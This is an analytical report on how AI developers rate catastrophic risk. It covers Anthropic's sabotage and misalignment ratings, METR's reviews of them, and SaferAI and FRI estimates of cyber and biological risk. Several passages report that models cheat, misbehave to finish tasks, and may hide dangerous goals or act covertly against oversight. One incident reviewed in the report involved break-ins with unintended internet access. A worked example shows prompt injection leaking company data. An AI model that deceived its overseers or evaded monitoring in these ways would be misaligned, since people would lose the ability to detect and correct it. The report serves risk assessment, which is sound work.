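The misdirected notice is a routine cost the company can pay. The other two risks could do serious damage, so the company may want insurance or a recovery plan even if it accepts them. An executive who sees only that all three are rated LOW has no reason to treat them differently.

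Wintle and colleagues note that people also read an ambiguous likelihood term differently when the possible harm is more serious. Ebert and colleagues point out that a 10% chance of triggering an avalanche is "unlikely" in the usual sense, but that telling a skier so could be misleading or even irresponsible. A team that avoids LOW for a disastrous but improbable event may be acting sensibly, but what looks like a likelihood rating then also reflects severity.

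Confidence is separate from probability and describes how good the assessor's grounds are for estimating how likely an event is. As Friedman and colleagues explain, most people would give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads and be very confident in that figure. Professionals also confuse the two. In 2017, US intelligence agencies judged that Russia's president had tried to help Donald Trump win the 2016 election. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" in this judgement, and the National Security Agency (NSA) had "moderate confidence". The report's key judgements contained none of the agencies' defined probability terms, so a reader can't tell whether the NSA thought the claim was less probable or only that the evidence was weaker.

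A "low" rating has the same ambiguity. Suppose two companies both put the chance of a leak at about 0.5% a year. The first has records covering 2,000 company-years at similar firms with similar controls, which include ten leaks. Sampling error gives a 95% range of about 0.2% to 0.9%, entirely within the lowest band.

The second company has no such records. Its team is 98% sure that the controls work, and puts the yearly chance at 0.1% if they do. It sees a 2% chance that attackers know a way around the controls, which would raise the yearly chance to 20%. The weighted average is 0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 20%, or about 0.5%.

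Both companies would write LOW, but they should react differently to a leak. The first would have 11 leaks in its records instead of ten, so its estimate would hardly change. After a leak, the second should think it about 80% likely that attackers have a way around the controls, because a leak is 200 times as likely if they do. Its estimate for the following year would rise to about 16%, which is a likelihood of 3 on the invented scale. The second company also has much more to gain from further testing, because a test for the suspected weakness could raise or lower its estimate a lot.

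Low confidence can raise a risk rating even without evidence of harm, as it did when Anthropic found a gap in its biological classifiers. A reader who saw only the new rating couldn't tell whether the company had become less sure of its safeguards or thought misuse had become more common.

Using numbers doesn't automatically solve this problem, since both companies would report 0.5%. Budescu and colleagues recommend that writers adjust the width of a range to fit the evidence. The first company could report 0.2 to 0.9%. The second could report 0.1% if its controls work and 20% if they don't, so the executives would also know what to investigate.

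Sometimes a team has no basis for estimating a likelihood. Kent wanted analysts to use the word "possible", without any adjective, only for important events whose odds they couldn't judge, so that readers would know to prepare for them. He said this was hard to admit to officials, who would ask what the analysts were paid for or threaten to take the question to someone less qualified. A register that requires a likelihood from 1 to 5 puts a security team under similar pressure, and the team may rate a risk that nobody understands as 1 because nobody has seen it happen. The team could avoid this by adding "not estimated" to the permitted ratings and leaving such risks out of the coloured totals.

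## What supports the "low" and "very low" ratings that AI developers publish?

Anthropic has published a series of reports that rate the catastrophic risks from its AI models with its safeguards in place. The ratings are short phrases such as "very low but not negligible", but Anthropic argues for them at length, and the August 2026 edition has 186 pages. Outsiders can therefore examine how Anthropic gets from its evidence to its ratings.

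### Four threats and their ratings

The February 2026 report by Anthropic covers the company's activities as a whole, including models that only its own staff use. It rates four threats:

| Threat | What could happen | Main mitigations | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | A model with wide access inside an organisation tampers with its systems or decisions and makes a later catastrophe more likely | Monitoring, security controls, tests for dangerous goals | Very low but not negligible |
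| Automated research | Models speed up technical research so much that they upset the balance of power or escape human control | Checks on the models' research abilities and goals | Very low |
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Individuals or small groups with few resources obtain such weapons | Classifiers, vetting of exempt users, searches for ways around the safeguards, protection against theft of the models | Very low but not negligible |
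| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Better-resourced groups create weapons far more destructive than COVID-19 | Checks on the models' abilities | Low, but with substantial uncertainty |

Right after its version of this table, Anthropic concludes that the risks are "low" for all four threats. In that sentence "low" includes "very low", but the table lists them as separate ratings.

The four ratings also rest on different kinds of evidence. For known weapons, Anthropic relied on its safeguards, because Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, had demonstrated extensive knowledge of biology and chemistry in tests. For automated research and novel weapons, it argued mainly that Opus 4.6 wasn't capable enough to do the harm. The mitigations for those two threats mostly consist of checking what the models can do, which prevents harm only if someone acts on the results. In a risk register,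 automated research would have a very low rating both before and after controls. A rating based on limited capability can go out of date as soon as a more capable model arrives.

A capability level describes what a model could do in the wrong hands, while a residual-risk rating describes how likely harm is once safeguards are in place. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of Astra, then its next model, because it couldn't rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. A very capable model that a company keeps on isolated machines may leave less residual risk than a weaker model that anyone can use. OpenAI's "critical" and Anthropic's "low" therefore measure different things and can't be used to rank the companies.

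Anthropic also assesses each risk in two ways. The marginal risk is what its own systems add to the risk from other developers' systems. The absolute, or industry-wide, risk is what the world would face if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's.

Marginal risk and total risk can differ greatly. Suppose ten developers offer models that would help an attacker equally well, and there is a 2% chance a year that someone uses one of them in an attack. If one developer withdrew its model, the attacker would switch to another, so that developer's marginal risk is close to zero. All ten could truthfully report a negligible marginal risk, even though the total risk is 2% a year. A reader who sees only "very low" therefore needs to know which risk the rating describes.

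### Four ratings of misalignment in a year

Anthropic has repeatedly rated the risk that a model does serious harm by acting against its developers' intentions. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) gave the first rating in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for reports that company policy might later require.

| Published | Main models | Risk pathways | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
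| October 2025 | Opus 4 and 4.1 | 9 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | 8 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | 6 | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and "Model 2", which is for internal use only | 8 | Low |

Each rating reflects the situation some weeks before it was published. For the pilot, Anthropic (2025) relied mainly on evidence up to August 20, about ten weeks before publication. According to The Next Web, the August 2026 report came out on August 14 and covers the period to July 15.

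The April rating appeared in Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model to date but rated the risk higher than before. These judgements are compatible because, in Anthropic's method, harm requires a model both to attempt something harmful and to succeed. Mythos Preview was much more capable than Opus 4.6, and staff let it work more independently. If a new model is half as likely to attempt something harmful but four times as likely to succeed, the risk doubles.

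Anthropic had also found errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It didn't think these errors posed a significant danger with Mythos Preview, but thought the same standard of care would be too low for more capable models.

The rating "very low, but higher than for previous models" records an increase in risk that a five-level register would not show, because the new and previous models would all be in the bottom band. It doesn't give the size of the increase, which could be a tenth or tenfold.

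In August, Anthropic raised the rating to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. By then it had changed its definition of the threat. The February definition included harm from a model's "more innocent mistakes" in high-stakes situations, but the April and August definitions excluded honest mistakes. In April, Anthropic also left out two of the eight pathways from February, both involving models at work inside other organisations, because only a small group of customers had access to Mythos Preview.

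A narrower risk should get an equal or lower rating if nothing else changes. The rise from "very low" to "low" may therefore understate how much Anthropic's view of the original risk changed. thezvi considers the exclusion a mistake in itself, because most of the harm in OpenAI's Hugging Face incident was incidental to what the models were trying to do.

The record for automated research is harder to follow. ai.rud.is reports that the August rating "stays at" low and counts two threats whose ratings rose. But the February table rates automated research "very low", by which three ratings rose. The February report supports both readings, because Anthropic called this risk "low for the time being" in the main text, as quoted by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). METR has used the two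 terms just as inconsistently. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) calls the same risk "low" in the summary and "very low" in the main assessment.

This looseness does little harm while "low" and "very low" both mean "not a serious worry at present", but it matters when a change from one to the other makes the news, as it did in August.

### Numbers near the words

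The February summary table gives no probabilities for "low" or "very low". thezvi, who went through the August report at length, knows of no strict definition that separates "very low", "low" and "medium", and so calls the conclusion "kind of vibey".

In February, Anthropic said that it was most concerned about sabotage that would raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by about half or more. An increase by half would take a likelihood of 2% to 3%. To calculate the added risk, a reader would also need the likelihood of successful sabotage, which Anthropic described only in words. It considered such an impact "very unlikely" if people closely review everything the models do, and "highly plausible" if models routinely do the work of senior technical staff with little oversight. In the 2% example, a 5% chance of successful sabotage would add 0.05 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe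 and a 0.1% chance would add 0.001 points, and either could be called "very low".

For automated research, Anthropic wrote in August that its staff had no consensus on a specific likelihood. Reporting this is more informative than forcing an estimate, but the summary rating of "low" doesn't reflect the lack of consensus.

Anthropic went furthest towards probabilities for novel biological weapons. According to thezvi, the August report estimates three steps:

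- For each group capable of it, the chance of a serious attempt is 1 to 10%.
- The chance that an attempt produces a weapon much worse than COVID-19 is 1 to 10%.
- If a group has such a weapon, the chance that someone releases it, deliberately or by accident, is 5 to 20% per decade.

Multiplying the three lowest figures gives a chance of one in 200,000 per decade for each group, and multiplying the three highest gives one in 500. Anthropic treats one in 50 per decade as a high estimate of the overall risk and mentions estimates as low as one in 20,000. Both estimates match the per-group figures if there are about ten such groups.

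These figures are for the catastrophe itself, not for Anthropic's contribution to it, so they don't define "low" either. But the highest estimate is 400 times the lowest, which shows how wide a range one word can cover. Even a small probability matters when the damage could be this large. Anthropic notes that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. Its high estimate is about 0.2% a year for an event at least ten times as damaging, so the expected damage would be at least twice as large.

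thezvi thinks the ranges are too low. Large states have tried to build such weapons before, and accidents happen. This is a useful disagreement, because someone could look up how many states have had biological weapons programmes and how often pathogens have escaped from laboratories. The dispute about misalignment is harder to settle. Anthropic rates that risk "low" and thezvi leans towards "medium", but neither gives a number. They may have the same probability in mind and differ only about what to call it.

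### Probability, harm and mitigation

The August report contains Anthropic's most explicit argument for a residual-risk rating. It calls a single computation misaligned if the computation could plausibly affect the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has written for Claude. The report defines the risk as the total catastrophic harm that Anthropic should expect from such computations after mitigation.

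Anthropic splits this risk into three kinds of misalignment. The first is misalignment that it has reason to think exists. The second is unknown and severe, and appears across a wide range of situations. The third is also unknown and severe, but appears only in particular contexts. For each kind, the risk is a product:

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × fraction of the harm that mitigation doesn't prevent

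This is correct by definition, as thezvi points out, so everything depends on the values. Anthropic gives them in words:

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Expected harm | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, by definition | Low | Likely |
| Unknown, in a wide range of situations | Very unlikely | No separate rating | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, in particular contexts | Low, together with harm | Low, together with probability | Likely |

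The case for "low" harm from known misalignment is that the models misbehave to finish a task rather than to pursue some larger aim. Anthropic considers widespread unknown misalignment very unlikely because it should have shown up in tests or in the logs of everyday use. It is less confident about misalignment in particular contexts, where its main evidence is experience with earlier models.

Anthropic's case for mitigation is partly that a model would usually have to try many times to cause a catastrophe, and Anthropic would probably catch at least one attempt. The chance of catching one grows with the number of attempts, as it does with the sampled monitoring of internal traffic. This argument doesn't cover harms that take a single attempt, so Anthropic argues separately about harms that it couldn't reverse.

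thezvi's counterexample is the three break-ins that Anthropic found only by reviewing its old cybersecurity tests, in which models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times. Such tests differ from everyday internal use, and those failures were far from catastrophic. Even so, the case counts against the assumption that staff will notice something simply because it happens often.

### Does "very low" follow?

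From these claims, Anthropic concludes that the risk it has analysed is "very low". Three problems stand in the way.

Known misalignment has "low" expected harm before mitigation, so mitigation must reduce it to "very low". The remaining harm is the original expected harm multiplied by the probability that mitigation fails, but Anthropic says only that mitigation is "likely". If that means a probability above 66%, as in the IPCC's definition, mitigation might prevent only two thirds of the harm. Without a scale for the ratings, nobody can tell whether a threefold reduction is enough to get from "low" to "very low".

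The three-part calculation covers only accidental misalignment that causes harm through one of eight listed pathways. Anthropic assesses other pathways separately, along with the risk that someone deliberately misaligns a model, which it rates "low". A total can't be smaller than any of its parts, so if deliberate misalignment alone is a "low" risk, the total is at least "low". thezvi makes this point too. It means Anthropic could have reached its final rating of "low" without the extra caution it gave as the reason.

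The most serious problem is that the factors depend on each other. Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving signs. Anthropic acknowledges that several of its other claims would fail if this one were false. Misalignment could then be more common than the tests suggest, and mitigation would also be weaker.

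The figures below are invented, and the amount of harm before mitigation is the same throughout:

| | Models can't act covertly | Models can act covertly | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that this is the true case | 95% | 5% | 100% |
| Chance of dangerous misalignment | 0.1% | 10% | 0.6% |
| Share of harm left after mitigation | 10% | 90% | 77% if misalignment exists |
| Product of the last two rows | 0.01% | 9% | 0.46% |

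An assessor who judged mitigation separately would average 10% and 90% over the two cases and conclude that 14% of the harm remains. Multiplying that by the 0.6% chance of misalignment gives a risk of about 0.08%, less than a fifth of the correct figure. The assessor has estimated how well mitigation works in general, but the formula requires an estimate of how well it works if dangerous misalignment exists, and in this example oversight has usually failed when it does. Assessors make the same mistake when they treat two layers of protection as independent even though one attack can defeat both.

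thezvi raises this objection to the claim that widespread unknown misalignment is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. If such misalignment exists, Anthropic has already failed to detect it, so there is less reason to trust the remaining safeguards. The objection doesn't reduce mitigation to zero, because a model could pass every test and still give itself away when it tried to do harm. But it does suggest that Anthropic's weakest claim about mitigation applies to the most dangerous kind of misalignment.

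### Raising a rating because of uncertainty

Anthropic wrote that its argument probably still supported a "very low" rating, but that it would assess the risk at the higher rating of "low" because of increased uncertainty, "in an abundance of caution".

Anthropic defines risk as expected harm, averaged over every possibility, including that its argument is wrong. In the invented figures, an assessor who is sure that models can't act covertly would put the risk at 0.01%. Allowing a 5% chance that the assessor is wrong raises it to 0.46%, and about 98% of that comes from that possibility. By Anthropic's definition, "low" is therefore a better rating than "very low", which describes the risk only if the argument holds.

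Like the classifier gap, the incidents can justify a higher rating even though none was a catastrophe. If they raised the estimated chance that models can act covertly from 2% to 5%, the overall risk in the example would be about 2.4 times as high. thezvi agrees that uncertainty alone justifies a rating of at least "low", even for someone who accepts all of Anthropic's claims.

How far uncertainty should raise a rating depends on the chance of error. With a 5% chance the rating might be "low", and with a 20% chance it might be "medium". Anthropic doesn't give this figure, so outsiders can check whether uncertainty moved the rating in the right direction, but not whether it moved it by the right amount.

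Anthropic's "low" ratings for novel weapons and misalignment don't mean the same thing, because Anthropic handled uncertainty differently in each. In February, it stated the uncertainty alongside the weapons rating ("low risk, but with substantial uncertainty"). In August, it included the uncertainty in the misalignment rating itself.

### METR's reviews of sabotage risk

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion in both of its reviews of sabotage risk, but had reservations about the reasoning. In its review of the pilot, it thought Opus 4 could be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests wouldn't reveal. An earlier draft of that review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. After Anthropic revised the report and answered questions, 3 significant and 9 minor issues remained.

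METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", and assessed four claims on which Anthropic had built its case:

| Anthropic's claim | METR's view of the reasoning | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Its current training is relatively unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, consistent goals | Sufficient | Yes |
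| Its assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Sufficient | Yes |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| Opus 4.6 can't reason secretly or carry out long plans well enough to do great harm easily | Significant issues | Yes |

The doubt about hidden goals also weakens the clean assessment. Suppose that, before the assessment, there was a 5% chance that the model had dangerous goals. If the assessment would detect such goals 90% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.5%. But if there is a 50% chance that the model could hide its goals completely, the detection rate falls to 45%, and a clean result lowers the chance only to about 2.8%.

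METR was doubtful because it expected Opus 4.6 to recognise many of the test scenarios as artificial, and because it knew of misaligned behaviour, such as cheating, that the assessment had missed. None of these cases was severe, but METR thought there could be others like them. Anthropic also hadn't indicated how much misaligned behaviour, or what kind, would count as a sign of dangerous goals, so almost any result would be compatible with the claim that the model had none.

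METR's other main objection was that Anthropic offered little evidence of an upper limit on what Opus 4.6 could do by itself. Anthropic relied mainly on a small survey of its employees, which METR didn't expect to catch new dangerous abilities reliably.

METR still agreed with the rating, partly because of evidence outside Anthropic's argument. Opus 4.6 had been publicly available for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic new display of ability, and METR would have been less confident without that record.

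This record is much better evidence about ability than about intentions. With so many people using a model, somebody would probably notice if it could do far more than the tests suggested. But a model that misbehaves only in rare, high-stakes situations could go months without a visible incident. The record therefore gives the most support to the fourth claim in the table and the least to the third, about which METR was uncertain.

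### "Very low" on the evidence of a survey

METR found that Anthropic's evidence didn't adequately support its "very low" rating for automated research. In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) says it would probably have disagreed with that rating if it had to rely only on the February report.

Most of the tests that Anthropic used to measure autonomous work had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance of less than 50%.

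An employee who thought the chance was 40% and one who thought it was 0.1% would have had to choose the same answer. Even if all 16 had chosen it, their typical estimate could have been 40%. A catastrophe is much less likely than a model being able to replace a junior researcher, so "very low" might still be correct. But most of the support for that rating would then have to come from the gap between replacing a researcher and causing a catastrophe, which the survey didn't ask about.

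Five of the 16 employees initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR also worried about following up only with people whose answers implied more risk, since employees may feel pressure to give a reassuring answer in a direct conversation. It had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, although it saw only summaries of the exchanges.

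The survey's wording could have had a similar effect. It told employees that Anthropic would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and the key question appeared in a table about abilities "we don't expect to see". METR's own experiments on AI and programmers' productivity had already made it sceptical that people can accurately judge how AI affects their work.

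METR's two further objections concern the argument itself, so a better survey wouldn't answer them. Anthropic used AI research as an early warning for all other fields because it assumed models would automate AI research first. METR thought this assumption was probably correct but wanted evidence. Anthropic also argued that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate research. METR replied that models could accelerate progress dramatically without full automation, for example by running every experiment while people chose the overall direction.

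METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on its own tests of the model and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. The rating was therefore probably right, but Anthropic's argument alone was not enough to support it.

Anthropic responded to some of METR's objections. METR expected Anthropic to correct the description of the survey, so it published a second version of its review that drops one significant and one minor issue. The other objections remained. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review. Anthropic didn't veto it or remove anything from it, but an organisation that needs a developer's permission to publish isn't fully independent of that developer. METR wants future agreements to let developers remove only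 sensitive information.

METR recommended a larger, neutrally worded survey that would let employees either enter any percentage or choose an answer such as "very unlikely", defined as less than 1%.

In August, Anthropic had a more concrete measure, a benchmark called CoBench. According to thezvi, it tests whether a model can find the underlying cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved, excluding those that Mythos Preview handles reliably. Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, Mythos Preview 54.8% and Model 2 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a score of about 85% would indicate a model that could fully replace its research staff.

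The August rating is easier to test than February's because later models can reach or miss that mark. But the mark is Anthropic's judgement and still refers to full replacement, so METR's objection about partial automation also applies to it. Anthropic kept the rating at "low" but, Axios reports, was less confident than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models.

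## Can risk before and after safeguards be stated as probabilities?

Several groups outside the AI companies have tried to put numbers on risks that developers rate in words. SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, has published models that estimate the yearly damage from cyberattacks with and without AI. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has asked experts how likely a human-caused epidemic is in a given year, how much that probability would rise with more capable AI, and how much safeguards would then lower it. Both groups rely on expert elicitation, a structured procedure for collecting and combining experts' estimates.

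In SaferAI's work, the "baseline" is a world in which attackers get no real help from AI. A pre-control rating in a risk register instead assumes that AI is available without safeguards. Showing the effect of safeguards therefore requires estimates for AI with and without them, but most of the published numbers compare AI without safeguards to no AI at all.

### From a scenario to a range of losses

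Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe SaferAI's six-step method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They developed it to model risks from cyberattacks but also intend it for risks from biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control over AI.

1. **Choose scenarios.** A cyberattack scenario combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack. The researchers' starting lists allow 560 combinations, and they keep a few that are plausible and in which AI is likely to help.
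2. **Split each scenario into parts.** The parts are the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of completing every step of the attack, and the damage from a success.
3. **Estimate the baseline.** The researchers use past frequencies, case studies and reports of incidents, and an outside expert reviews the result.
4. **Choose indicators of what the AI can do.** They use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Studies of people working with and without AI would be better evidence, but they cost more and go out of date with each new model.
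5. **Elicit the change that AI makes.** Experts estimate each part again, on the assumption that a given benchmark task is the hardest one the AI can reliably solve.
6. **Combine the estimates.** A computer draws a value for each part at random from the experts' ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. The result of this Monte Carlo simulation is a range of possible losses.

In the second step, an expert can judge a narrow question, such as whether the attacker gains administrator rights, more easily than whether the whole attack succeeds. But a list of narrow questions leaves out attack routes nobody thought of, and experts may picture different attacks while answering the same questions.

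In the fifth step, each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two extremes. The experts then discuss their answers and revise them privately. They don't have to agree, because the researchers combine the final answers mathematically.

The invented company could use the same arithmetic for its prompt injection risk. Three steps have to happen for an attempt to succeed, and each percentage assumes that the previous step has happened. The values match the success rates assumed earlier.

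| | Before the two controls | With the two controls |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders who try | 20 | 20 |
| Attempts by each in a year | 5 | 5 |
| Hidden instructions reach the assistant | 40% | 4% |
| The assistant follows them | 2% | 2% |
| The data leave the company | 50% | 10% |
| Chance of a leak per attempt | 0.4% | 0.008% |
| Chance of at least one leak in a year | 33% | 0.8% |
| Expected yearly loss, at $3 million a leak | $1.2 million | $24,000 |

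So far these are only best guesses. Suppose that each of the three percentages in the right-hand column could equally well be a third of the best guess, the best guess itself, or three times as high. That gives 27 equally likely combinations:

| Chance of at least one leak in a year | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Under 0.1% | 4 |
| 0.3% | 6 |
| 0.8% | 7 |
| 2.4% | 6 |
| 7% | 3 |
| 19% | 1 |

The middle value is still 0.8%, but the average is 2.3%, because the high combinations are much further from the middle than the low ones. On the team's scale, the likelihood rises from 1 to 2 and the total goes from green to amber. The rating changed only because the team included its uncertainty about its best guesses, which stayed the same. There is also a 37% chance that the yearly risk is above the 1% limit for the lowest band.

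This calculation assumes that the errors in the three percentages are independent. If a single mistaken assumption made all three too low or too high, the average would be about 6.7%, a likelihood of 3. Murray and colleagues partly allow for this by taking all the values in each simulation run from the same expert, so if an expert is pessimistic about every step, the whole run reflects that.

### Nine models of cyberattacks

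*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, ranging from the diversion of invoice payments by amateurs to the theft of secrets by state agencies.

The researchers describe their ransomware scenario most fully. Ten criminal groups of about ten people each break into small firms, steal their data, encrypt their files and demand payment. The researchers estimate that without AI, each group makes 200 attempts a year, 6.4% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim about $0.8 million. The total is about $102 million a year (10 × 200 × 6.4% × $0.8 million).

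The estimate of 200 attempts a year shows how uncertain the inputs are. The researchers calculated 150 from the time an attack takes, 350 from known successes, and 400 from the income a group needs to stay together. They settled on 200, with a range of 75 to 500. Varying only this input across that range puts the yearly damage anywhere from $38 million to $256 million. Criminals rarely publish their failures, and many published counts of "attempts" seem to include every phishing email or website scan.

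To estimate the change due to AI, the researchers used two benchmarks, Cybench (40 hacking exercises) and BountyBench (40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards). In October 2025, when they ran their simulations, the best AI systems solved 55% of the tasks on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. With AI at that level, the estimated damage was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and it increased most in the amateurs' scenario. The estimate was significantly higher again for a hypothetical AI that could solve every task.

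In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large firms, the estimated damage fell. One explanation, from the estimators' written reasons, is that AI of that time would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. The other is a side effect of the method. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the researchers use a distribution with mean (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6, where *a* is the lowest value, *m* the most likely and *b* the highest. Suppose the baseline is most likely 10, with a range of 1 to 100, and the estimate with AI is most likely 12, with a range of 5 to 20. The most likely value rises by a fifth, but the mean falls by almost half, from 23.5 to about 12.2, only because the second range is narrower.

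This happened because most of the estimates came from a language model. The researchers approached 43 human experts, and nine of them estimated the effect of AI in one scenario, ransomware against small firms. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

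In the one scenario that both human and simulated experts assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities for individual steps were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. If the same bias affects the other eight scenarios, their results are much too low. Murray and colleagues call all the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

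The human experts weren't uniformly careful either. One gave an estimate that was a third of the baseline and seems to have ignored it, and another gave the same answer however capable the AI was. Experts who treat disagreement as a reason for doubt should give wider ranges when their best guesses are far from the group's average. The correlation between range width and distance from the average was 0.38 on average, but it varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. The width of a range may therefore reflect real uncertainty for some experts and mostly habit for others.

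### How far experts disagree about one step

An earlier SaferAI pilot covered a single step, which makes the disagreement easier to see. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) described a criminal group that tricks an employee of a large American company with a targeted email. They told experts that, without AI, the group would then have a 25% chance of creating working malware, and asked how that chance would change if the group had an AI that could solve a particular Cybench task but nothing harder.

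The researchers chose five tasks of increasing difficulty. The fastest human team had solved the easiest in 7 minutes and the hardest in five and a half hours. For each task, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read the material and answer, five minutes to discuss, and two and a half to revise.

| AI available to the group | Chance of creating working malware |
|---|---|
| None (given to the experts) | 25% |
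| Models available at the time | 30–35% |
| A model that can solve all of Cybench | 40–65% |

If nothing else in the attack changed, models of that time would make the whole attack 1.2 to 1.4 times as likely to succeed. A model that had mastered Cybench would make it 1.6 to 2.6 times as likely. The experts agree that the models help attackers, but the size of the effect is very uncertain even for one of an attack's several steps.

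The sample was also tiny. Of 20 people invited, 11 accepted and 7 answered every question. The researchers dropped the answers of two experts who had misread the question, so the results may rest on as few as five complete sets of answers. Murray and colleagues reported that opinions diverged widely and warned against reading precise probabilities off the curve they drew through the averages. They concluded that benchmarks need to resemble real attacks more closely and that elicitation needs robust methods. The later cyber study gave experts weeks instead of minutes, but it added only two participants to the seven who had finished the pilot.

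### Adding the safeguards

Neither SaferAI study estimates the risk with safeguards. The experts in the pilot had to assume that the criminals could use the AI's full abilities, either by tricking it or by having their own copy. The nine cyber risk models are based on the same assumption. Murray and colleagues explain that even the best AI models remained easy enough to trick that determined attackers could use most of their abilities. The cyber risk models therefore describe something like the risk before controls.

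They suggest a later version could multiply by the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access. This probability has to be applied to the right quantity. Suppose AI without safeguards would triple ransomware damage from $102 million to $306 million a year, and safeguards keep 80% of attackers from using it.

| | Yearly damage |
|---|---|
| No AI | $102 million |
| AI without safeguards | $306 million |
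| AI with safeguards, factor applied to the whole total | $61 million |
| AI with safeguards, factor applied only to the increase | $143 million |

The $61 million figure can't be right, because it would mean the safeguards also stopped attacks that never needed AI. Attackers whom the safeguards block can still attack as they did before. The correct figure is the baseline plus 20% of the increase.

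The safeguards reduce AI's added damage by a factor of 5 but total damage by a factor of only about 2.1. A developer could accurately describe this result with either figure, but a reader who sees only a "fivefold reduction" might credit the safeguards with more than they achieve.

Safety cases can also combine threats and safeguards. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. According to Murray and colleagues, Barrett and other researchers have proposed one that estimates overall risk from evidence about threats and about how well safeguards on access to a model work.

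High confidence in the conclusion is hard to reach because it may depend on many claims. If it needs ten independent claims to be true and each has a 95% chance, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%. To reach 95% for the conclusion, the developer would need about 99.5% for each claim. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their own method partly shares this problem, but they think it can still support confident statements because it carries whole ranges through the calculation. For instance, it could support 90% confidence that expected damage exceeds a certain amount, even if nobody knows the exact figure.

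### Biological risk with and without safeguards

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), a study by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), comes closest to a before-and-after rating in numbers. FRI recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. According to FRI's memo summarising the study, they forecast the annual risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people.

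The median expert estimated a baseline risk of 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI gained several hypothetical abilities. One was matching a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems.

The experts also considered the combined effect of two measures. Developers of the most advanced models would have to keep them proprietary and protect them against attempts to get around their safeguards. Major economies would require companies that make synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the two measures would bring the risk "back close to baseline".

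These probabilities are much more informative than three ratings in words would be. On the invented company's scale, the likelihood would rise from 1 to 2 and, if the safeguards work, probably return to 1. The probabilities show that the increase is fivefold. If the yearly risk stayed constant for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3% at the baseline and 14% with more capable AI.

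However, the safeguards result is for two other scenarios, in which AI allows 10% or 50% of non-experts to synthesise influenza, so the same measures would not necessarily reduce the 1.5% to about 0.3%.

Part of the reduction also comes from screening orders of genetic material, which depends on governments and another industry. Screening would also hinder attackers who don't use AI, so it could lower the risk below the baseline. A combined result close to the baseline could therefore include some remaining risk from AI, offset by fewer attacks that don't involve AI. To cite the study in support of its own safeguards, an AI company would need a separate estimate of their effect.

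The baseline may already include some risk from AI. In a chart of the forecasts for 2028, FRI compares its scenarios with an unconditional forecast, in which experts could allow for whatever help from AI they expected. If some did, risk that fell back to that level would still include some risk from AI.

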